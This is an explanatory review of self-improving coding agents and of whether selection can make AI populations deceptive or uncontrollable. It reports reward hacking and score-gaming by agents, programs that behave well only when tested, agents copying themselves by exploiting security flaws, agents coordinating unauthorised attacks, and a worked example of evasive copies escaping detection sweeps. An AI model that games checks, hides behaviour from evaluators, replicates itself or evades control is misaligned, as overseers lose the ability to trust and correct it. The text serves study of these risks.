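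Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps between versions on that benchmark are probably too large to be due to chance. The SWE-bench comparison is weaker because the versions had unequal budgets. A full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, so a version that produces more working agents also costs more to test. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth the extra money, and they report that progress without self-editing tapered off early, but they did not compare the versions at equal cost.

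### Choosing parents by their descendants

DGM's parent rule relies on high-scoring agents having good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants in finished searches. In searches run with DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another 2025 system, which always edits the best agent so far, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. Across the four cases, an agent's own score explained only 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

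Their own system (HGM) therefore scores a parent by its whole lineage, as the fraction solved of all the tasks that the agent and its descendants have attempted. Suppose agent X solved 12 of 20 tasks and its offspring solved 18 of 60, while agent Y solved 8 of 20 and its offspring 33 of 60. X has the better individual score, 60% against 40%, but Y's lineage solved 51% of its tasks and X's only 38%, so HGM would favour Y.

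The lineage score correlated better with the best descendant's score, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circular reasoning, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch containing the best descendant.

The weak correlation for individual scores is partly a result of how it was measured. In any successful search, the initial agent has a low score, but the best agent descends from it. The same is often true of its early offspring. Such cases lower the correlation even if, among the agents available at a given moment, the higher scorers make better parents. Random error in the scores lowers it further. The finding is good evidence that a single score is a poor guide, but it doesn't show how much a search loses by using one.

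HGM also spends its tests differently. DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, while HGM assigns one task at a time:

- To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from a range centred roughly on the lineage's success rate, and the highest draw wins. The range is wide for lineages with few results, so they still get chances.
- To choose which agent to test next, it does the same with each agent's own record.
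- It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 100 tests there can be about 16 agents, and after 800 about 55.

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same initial agent and up to 800 task attempts. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the initial agent solved 24, SICA's best agent 30, DGM's 32 and HGM's 34. SICA had stopped working properly after 360 attempts because its requests grew too long for the model. HGM and DGM also differed by about two tasks on Polyglot. These margins are too small to establish that selecting by lineage produces better agents. The difference in processor time is clearer, with HGM using 517 hours on SWE-bench and DGM 1,231. But HGM also ran its edits and tests in parallel without making them wait for one another, so its way of choosing parents may not explain the time saved.

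This comparison is the closest thing to an independent replication of DGM, run by a different group that adapted the original code. DGM improved its agent again, but by 13 points on SWE-bench instead of 30, and by 7 on Polyglot instead of 24. Among other differences, the newer experiment used newer models and a smaller budget. Its initial agent also solved 40% of the SWE-bench tasks instead of 20%, which left less room for improvement.

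### Later self-editing agents

DGM and HGM show an agent one failed task at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds two kinds of edit that use comparisons. In one, the agent compares two of its own attempts at different tasks to look for a recurring weakness. In the other, the agent takes a task it failed, studies how an agent from another lineage handled it, and tries to adopt the useful behaviour without copying any code.

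Suppose a task requires five features of the scaffold to work. If an agent fails the task, any of the five could be the cause. Two failed tasks with the same cause may have only one or two of their required features in common, so comparing them can narrow down the cause. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this kind, comparisons raise the chance of a correct fix if the evidence is sound. They set the size of this advantage by hand in their simulation, so it shows only how much a search would gain if comparisons help. Finding out whether they do requires experiments with real agents.

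In those experiments, evolving the scaffold raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The evolved scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that figure doesn't show how much the scaffold added without a score for the initial scaffold on the same model. Both results are the team's own measurements.

Other successors let more of the system evolve. People wrote DGM's diagnosis instructions specifically for coding, and the agents cannot change them. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), this limits DGM's ability to improve itself in other fields. The paper's own version makes the procedure that proposes edits editable too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves the evaluators along with the agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. This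 is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution, because a single agent revises itself without competing variants to select from.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 50.0% for DGM, 56.7% for HGM and 78.3% for the Mendel system on sets of SWE-bench tasks. These scores can't be used to rank the methods, because each system used a different language model, and DGM's score comes from 200 tasks while the others come from 60.

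### How much does the model contribute?

The model doesn't change during a run, so it cannot cause the improvement within that run. But it limits what a scaffold can achieve, and replacing it can matter more than evolving the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues swapped other models into the initial and the best evolved agents from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
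| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold helped every model. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, switching the initial agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score more than 80 iterations of evolution with o3-mini. Adding the evolved scaffold to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score by only about one more point, or three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this conclusion, but the Polyglot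 results suggest that evolution had mostly compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

Wang and colleagues' largest experiment had a similar result. They ran HGM with GPT-5 mini for 8,000 task attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search. With GPT-5 mini, the initial agent solved 72 of these tasks, the evolved agent solved 83, and SWE-agent, the best agent designed by people, solved 82. With the larger GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 101.

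The scaffold can still make a large difference. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds with each of three models, running every pair three times on 350 tasks. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the best and worst scaffolds were 24.3 percentage points apart. The gaps between scaffolds depended on the model. The nanobot scaffold was 10.3 points behind the best with Qwen but only 2.1 points behind with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A search that starts from a poor scaffold can therefore produce a large gain that would be smaller with a better starting point or a different model.

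### Noise, overfitting and leaked tasks

Choosing the best of many agents also selects for luck. Suppose 40 identical agents each have an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks. Their scores average 50%, but the best of them would score about 64% on average. Luck matters less in real searches, because agents almost always solve some tasks and almost always fail others. But the best score in an archive still tends to be higher than the agent's true success rate, and a fresh test is needed to correct it.

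DGM's Polyglot scores show a drop of this kind. The initial agent did equally well on the 50 search tasks and the full benchmark, but the evolved agent scored 38.0% on the search tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark, which cut the gain by almost a third. In HGM's long run, the gain was 8.2 points on the search tasks and 5.3 on unseen tasks. Some of each gain was therefore luck or specific to the search tasks, but most of it was not.

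Early results can also be misleading, because easy tasks finish first when HGM runs many tests at once. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, but their success rates then fell quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

DGM's diagnosis step could also cause overfitting, because o1 sees the hidden tests for the failed task when it proposes an improvement. An agent could end up with answers written into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits by hand and found no sign of this. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent, and copied SWE-bench answers could not explain that gain.

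Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench tasks had probably appeared in the models' training data, which was one reason they added Polyglot. Concern about this contamination led Wang and colleagues (2026) to test their agent on newer tasks as well. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it solved 27.0% of them, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. That comparison is with other teams' systems, so it doesn't measure how much evolution improved the agent.

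Contamination alone cannot explain why an agent improves during a search. Its model's training data stays the same throughout, so contamination would inflate the scores of the initial and evolved agents alike. But a better scaffold might also help the model reproduce a solution it remembers, and scores on old tasks cannot distinguish this from greater skill.

### Transfer to other tasks

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, only 4.5 percentage points more than the initial agent. One likely reason is that Polyglot exercises usually involve writing a single file, so evolving agents on them selects only weakly for the ability to find and change code across a large project.

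Different scaffolds seem to suit different kinds of work. *EvoX* (2026) compared six of them on five groups of tasks and found no overall winner. Its own scaffold came first on Polyglot with 64.7%, while Pi came first on Terminal-Bench with 60.7%, against EvoX's 57.3%. An agent that evolves on a single benchmark may therefore specialize in it, as the Core War programs did when they evolved against a single opponent.

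## Does selection always make a population better?

Selection favours programs that leave more copies, and these are not always the programs that do their intended job best. Even average fitness can fall when selection operates in every generation. In April 2026, Harris worked out mathematically when this can happen in a population of AI systems that design their own successors, and what would prevent it.

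### Programs on a branching tree

In the model, each program designs successors according to fixed probabilities, and those successors design their own, forming a branching tree with one original program at its root. A random mutation can reverse an earlier one, but a redesigned program may have little in common with its parent, so Harris assumes that no program ever reappears.

Humans don't control which successors a program designs. They decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and this amount is the program's fitness. A program with a fitness of 2 has twice as many successors as one with a fitness of 1.

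The *lineage exponent* of a program is the long-run growth rate of its lineage. If one copy has Z(s) descendants after s generations, the exponent is the value that the s-th root of Z(s) approaches as s increases.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After s generations, A has 4 × 1.2^(s−1) descendants and B has 1.5^(s−1). The table shows how the population changes if the two start in equal numbers.

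| Generation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share descended from B | 50% | 20% | 33% | 54% | 74% | 95% |

A's exponent is 1.2 and B's is 1.5. A's own high fitness gives its lineage a head start but doesn't affect the exponent, because the s-th root of 4 approaches 1 as s grows.

If a lineage's average fitness varies over time, its exponent is the geometric mean of those averages. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 eventually displaces it, even though the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5.

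Harris proves that if a lineage has a lower exponent than the original program, its share of the population eventually falls to zero, even if it becomes common for a while. Survival of the flattest is similar, because the slower organism wins by having more viable offspring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also scores agents by their descendants, but it can count only tasks already attempted. Nobody can measure the exponent for a real program, because it depends on an endless future.

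### When average fitness falls

In the model, successors can be worse than their parents. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor. If each successor is less fit than its parent, average fitness falls in every generation, and there are no alternatives to select from.

Choosing how successors are designed doesn't guarantee improvement either, because bad designs can lower fitness by more than selection raises it, as broken copies did in the earlier example of Fisher's theorem.

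Having each program propose itself as a successor is a partial safeguard. Harris shows that if every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least η times the best reachable fitness. With η at 10% and a best fitness of 5, this lower bound is only 0.5, and average fitness can keep rising and falling.

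His stronger condition requires every program to have a chance of at least η of producing a *locked copy*. A locked copy is as fit as the program that produced it, and its only successors are copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest fitness that the original program's descendants can reach or approach.

This happens because unlocked programs keep losing successors to the locked group. Suppose the best reachable fitness is 2 and η is 5%. An unlocked program leaves at most 2 successors, and at least 5% of them are locked, so the unlocked group can grow by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.99 grow by a factor of 1.99, so they become a hundred times more common relative to the unlocked group in about 100 generations. Locked copies of worse programs also fall behind, because their lower fitness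 limits their growth.

The maximum in this theorem is the highest fitness in this tree, and that fitness may be low. Harris also proves that locked copies, which design nothing new, eventually make up almost the whole population.

Locking guarantees less when fitness has no upper limit, because a new program can be so fit that its successors outnumber all earlier locked copies, and most of those successors may be useless. Harris constructs a tree in which, with η at 5%, nearly 95% of the population can have zero fitness at any time while average fitness rises without limit.

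### When deception raises fitness

High fitness is good for people only if fit programs are useful. Harris therefore treats usefulness as a separate quantity that fitness may predict imperfectly. If average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower limits, then under locking it settles at the level the fittest programs provide. This guarantee fails if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, since a few bad programs may still appear.

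He then considers fitness with two sources:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

Deception here means anything that makes human evaluators rate a program above its real ability. It requires no intention, and Harris considers it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs in his model. He proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program can make locked copies, the contributions of real ability and deception to fitness both converge to their highest reachable values.

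For example, suppose the most capable programs gain 10 units of fitness from capability, and some of them gain another 2 from deception. The deceptive programs then multiply 1.2 times as fast as the honest ones. If they start at one for every 1,000 honest programs, they become the majority after 38 generations. If deception adds only 0.1, this takes about 700 generations. Harris's model leaves out drift, so programs with even the smallest advantage eventually take over. In a real population, chance could outweigh a very small advantage.

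The result depends on capability and deception evolving independently, so that one program can have the most of both. If the code that misled evaluators took up running time and reduced the capability contribution from 10 to 7, the deceptive program's total would be 9, and the honest program would win.

Harris calls his conclusions provisional and admits to other simplifications. His programs don't communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to the rest of the population or to human behaviour, so the model can't represent anything like Tierra's parasites. The tree also rules out combining two programs, though many systems based on language models do this routinely.

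As a remedy, he proposes allotting computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgment, so that programs would gain nothing from misleading human evaluators. He acknowledges that this would not prevent *reward hacking*, in which a program raises its score without doing the intended job.

### What automatic scores have selected

Researchers knew about reward hacking long before language models could write programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a difference between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show what can happen but not how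 often.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl. Instead they became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

A later researcher, Krcah, tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy top on a long pole, and as they toppled over, the foot of the pole swung into the air.

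In several of the anecdotes, a result met every stated requirement, but an expert could easily see it was wrong. One evolved system of lenses performed twice as well as earlier designs, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Physicists looking for a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms got a solution with all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model, got a result that violated another physical law, and ended the collaboration. An algorithm for repairing faulty programs produced a sorting program that passed its tests without sorting anything.

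Sometimes flawed test data let poor solutions succeed. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. The networks scored well but ignored most of the information about the objects. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by switching its answer each time. Presenting the objects in random order fixed this.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

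Charles Ofria had a similar problem in an experiment with digital organisms. He wanted to study how they withstood mutations without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed level at first, then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the organisms received the same inputs in every test and had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. In the main population, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

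He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising because some fast organisms still passed by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

No human judged these organisms, and nothing suggests that they could represent a test or an experimenter. A mutation survived the filter if it made an organism appear slow in the test but left it fast elsewhere. The programs in Google's 2026 experiment that halted early only when tested arose the same way. Harris's remedy would remove the advantage of misleading people, but an automatic test can still favour programs that behave well only during the test.

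### Score-gaming in systems built on language models

A language model can make reward hacking more inventive. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reward hacks are a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. A second AI agent reviewed each experiment's set-up and caught many common loopholes beforehand, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

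*SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, who measured reward hacking in agents that repeatedly improve code. The score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of cases when the agents tried to speed up programs for graphics processors, and in 46.8% of cases on a set of algorithm problems.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for ways to reduce hallucination, meaning false output from the language model. One self-edited agent scored highly without solving the problem. Such cases were more common when the agents could see the checks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks omit qualities such as safety, a self-improvement loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations.

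Reward hacking can also decrease under selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a lineage of agents selected on a numeric grade. On GPU tasks not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% in the original agent to 39% in one descendant and 32% in a later one. An agent designed by people had a rate of 39%. The study did not identify which rewrites caused the drop.

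This result doesn't conflict with Harris's theorem, which applies only if gaming the score increases a program's fitness. A trait that doesn't affect the score can become rarer because rewriting is biased against it, or because it happens to occur alongside a trait that lowers the score. One lineage is too little evidence to tell whether such a decline is typical.

### Losing what the score leaves out

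A program can also get better at the scored task while losing another quality that people value. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow).

Their workflow experiment is the closest to evolution by selection. For 20 rounds, a system called AFlow proposed new workflows and scored them on a set of programming problems. The researchers then tested the original workflow and the best new one on separate requests for harmful code. The share of requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

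The best workflow generated three answers independently and had the model combine them. The combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which could be the more dangerous one when the request was harmful. This risk was not obvious from the workflow's design, and the programming score did not measure it. Shao and colleagues compared one evolved workflow with its starting point, using a single language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often such searches weaken refusals.

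In the other experiments, a single agent revised itself, as Live-SWE-agent does. The effects were still large. After a coding agent stored lessons from three rounds of programming tasks in its memory, it also refused far fewer harmful requests. Shao and colleagues tried to reverse both declines by adding a cautionary instruction.

| What changed | Requests refused before | After | After, with the added instruction |
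|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent received human-style ratings. It behaved steadily until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Afterwards it favoured refunds, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In 71.8% of cases on average, leading models chose the kind of action that had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the user or the business. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced this to 51.4%, and it never happened when the models had no memory. The researchers designed these cases to expose the problem, so the percentages do not measure how common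 it would be in ordinary use.

### Do objective tests solve the problem?

Objective tests solve the part of the problem that Harris targeted, because a program can't gain copies by misleading people if their opinions don't affect how many copies it leaves. This matters because a single undeserved high rating was enough to change the customer-service agent's behaviour.

The automatic measures used to score Sims's creatures, Ofria's organisms and the sorting program all went wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) explains that any available action that raises the score is in effect part of the task. If interfering with the evaluation is an easier way to raise the score than solving the problem, selection will favour interference. Even when a test is objective, its designer has to find and block such actions, or measure something they cannot affect.

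Removing people from the process can also remove a useful check. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that Marc Schoenauer used to infer underground rock structure from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its solutions scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody experienced with such data would accept.

People can inspect a sample of the results and use what they find to correct the test, without rating every program. Looking good to an inspector then helps a program less than it would if every rating determined the number of copies. It still helps somewhat, because an inspector who discards suspicious programs is also part of the filter, and programs whose faults the inspector misses still leave copies.

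Ofria could eventually control his organisms because he could directly measure the trait he cared about, their copying rate, in the environment where it mattered. A coding agent's usefulness cannot be measured as directly. The closest substitute is the agent's performance on new tasks that were not used in selection, and it works only as long as the results do not determine which agents the system copies next.

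## Do AI agents already evolve outside the laboratory?

Companies and individuals now run language-model agents on ordinary computers. In the loosest sense these agents already evolve, because people copy some versions more than others. There is no public evidence that they evolve as Tierra's programs did, by copying themselves and competing for memory. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI could soon start evolving in this stronger sense. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one.

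### Copying, inheritance and survival

A company that offers an agent runs many copies at once and starts more when demand rises. Each copy normally stops when its task ends, and it leaves no offspring. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the biologist Rainey (2026) describes today's language models as "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate in one continuing system instead of a line of parents and offspring.

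AI agents can copy themselves in tests. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that existing systems have done so. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that more than half of 21 models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying, though some models never made more copies than they needed. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite a 2026 test in which models exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission, and add that this ability is not yet a consequence of evolution.

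*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay from 2022, sets a stricter standard, under which computers could evolve into humanity's successors only if they replicated entirely without human help and kept getting better at replicating. The tests provide evidence about the first requirement but not the second, which takes many generations of copies that differ from one another.

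Inheritance is strong among models but weak among running agents. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can retrain a model or merge it with another and publish a new version that keeps most of what its parent had. An agent can change by writing a lesson into its memory, but the lesson reaches another agent only if a person or program copies the memory. To judge whether a deployed system can become a lineage, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking it for five properties: the ability to create new instances, traits that persist from one instance to the next, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to the outside world. They also cite an agent that refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, but this is still a single agent revising itself.

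Differences between versions affect which ones persist. Suppose a company runs 500 copies of each of two versions of an agent, finds that customers prefer one, and changes the split to 600 copies of that version and 400 of the other. The preferred version's share has risen as the share rule predicts, and Lewontin's conditions hold. But the company made the copies, and it could reverse the split the next day.

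In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a message board to share what they had learned about security flaws and to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) treat this as a case of agents recruiting others that were already running. Information can spread through a population this way without any agent descending from another.

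### Viruses and worms

Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves between machines without permission since the 1980s, so they meet the copying condition better than any AI agent in ordinary use. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, still lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they have no source of mutations. New versions come mainly from people, who write another virus once defenders learn to recognise the last one.

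Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that some viruses alter their own code, which helps them evade antivirus software. This resembles mutation, but it need not lead to evolution. Suppose antivirus software recognises nine out of ten disguises and every copy of a virus gets a new random one. One copy in ten survives, but its offspring don't inherit its disguise, so the software catches nine out of ten of them as well. If offspring kept their parent's disguise apart from rare changes, the software would miss the survivors' descendants until its makers updated it.

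The record therefore suggests that virus authors, rather than selection among copying errors, produced most of the changes. The evidence is thin, because Boudry and Friederich mention viruses only in passing and do not survey malware. Viruses are also an imperfect guide to AI agents, because a virus depends on its author for most useful changes, while an agent that can edit code could rewrite its own copies, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

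| Population | What makes the copies | Main source of differences | What decides which copies persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Tierra | The programs | Random errors | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | An outside procedure | The agents' edits | Benchmarks that researchers chose |
| Open-weight models | Developers and users | Retraining and merging | Developers' and users' choices |
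| Most computer viruses | The viruses | Their authors | Defenders, and how well the virus spreads |

### The case that evolving AI would be dangerous

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that Lewontin's conditions will hold for AI. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his reasoning, there will be many AI systems, they will differ in fitness, and some of their features will be kept and copied more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to apply to AI systems that far surpass people, so he expects selfish systems to spread. He also expects them to win any competition with humans, because programs multiply much faster than organisms.

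Müller, Steels and Szathmáry built on this argument. According to their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, *evolvable AI* means systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, gives much of the reasoning, and Boudry quotes other parts of the paper at length. It has six main steps:

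1. In an open environment, selection favours whatever leaves more copies. Tierra produced parasites and cheats even though its programs were very simple.
2. A replicator does not have to be intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.
3. People and AI systems depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copier will sooner or later divert resources that people need.
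4. AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, through open-ended searches such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and through open-weight models that anyone can copy and alter.
5. Breeding is not a safe alternative. Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour, which do not affect human control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control.
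6. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, it selects for the ability to evade control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million copies of an agent are running without permission, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that makes them harder to detect. Each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply at equal rates until there are a million again. The evasive copies' share rises from 0.01% to 0.5% after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three. This happens only if the agents can multiply between sweeps and pass on the trait. Without regrowth, three sweeps would leave about 13 copies.

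Evolving AI could also change faster than organisms do, because a program can pass on what it has learned and deliberately improve its design. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, central human control.

Their fourth step has the least support. Boudry objects that researchers choose the benchmarks in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is true, and that none of its agents reproduce on their own outside the laboratory.

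### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept Lewontin's conditions as a minimal definition, but accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "selection" partway through his argument. The conditions cover every kind of selection, including selective breeding, but Hendrycks bases his prediction of selfishness on wild organisms, whose evolution nobody directs. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between directed and undirected selection, as Godfrey-Smith does within biology, but Boudry and Friederich think it is crucial to which traits evolve.

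Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. Breeders wanted many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, so they killed aggressive animals or did not let them breed. The dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and reproduced at different rates, but they became the opposite of selfish. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs selected for viciousness instead. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. By this definition AI is domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models.

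They also argue that AI development differs greatly from textbook evolution. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and they sometimes replace whole designs at once. Engineers can also partly foresee what a change will do.

The argument is weaker on concealment. An AI system that understood how people select AI systems might hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so this cannot explain how selection makes systems selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without prompting designers to select against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. But Ofria's digital organisms, which had no prior aim to conceal anything, gradually evolved to copy themselves slowly only when tested, and in Harris's model,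 deception spreads if it adds to fitness. Ofria noticed and corrected the problem, as Boudry and Friederich expect designers to do, but developers can't yet measure selfishness as directly as he measured copying rates.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. They add that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, so blind selection would not necessarily take over.

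### Who counts as a breeder?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in their April paper that the domestication argument assumes central control. Even if a company selects for docility, a platform may later favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and attackers may favour versions that attack well. Boudry replies that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. Dogs and medieval crops came from the uncoordinated decisions of thousands of people, and varied aims make it less likely that all lineages will become selfish. In *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

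This distinction helps with prediction, because a version that spreads only when people copy it will disappear if they stop. It is less reassuring about harm. Boudry accepts that AI systems bred to be addictive or to attack could do social damage, and he and Friederich acknowledge that competition between companies can produce results that no company intended.

Boudry also rejects the idea that selecting for intelligence weakens control. He notes that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This supports his claim that ability alone does not create a drive to dominate. But skill at chess gives a program no way to copy itself or mislead its users, so the example does not address the worry that a general-purpose agent's skills could help it evade control.

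In July 2026 PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's case, along with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If 1,000 test cases reveal no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. They also argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Finally, they invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

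Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their visible traits, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misses a rare fault has one bad litter, while a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy. His reply on deception is stronger. In biology, a deceiver gains offspring or survival at another's expense, whereas deceiving a particular user has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. If users rewarded convincing falsehoods and developers trained the next version on those ratings, deception would affect future copies, but people would still control the copying. Boudry also objects that precaution ignores the benefits lost by giving up a technology, and he blames restrictions on nuclear power for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution.

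### How long would it take?

Both sides want to keep self-copying agents from being released, but they differ over how soon such agents might become dangerous. The April paper asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first identified. Boudry answered that the virus came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues said he had misread the comparison, which was about known dangers that stricter regulation could have limited.

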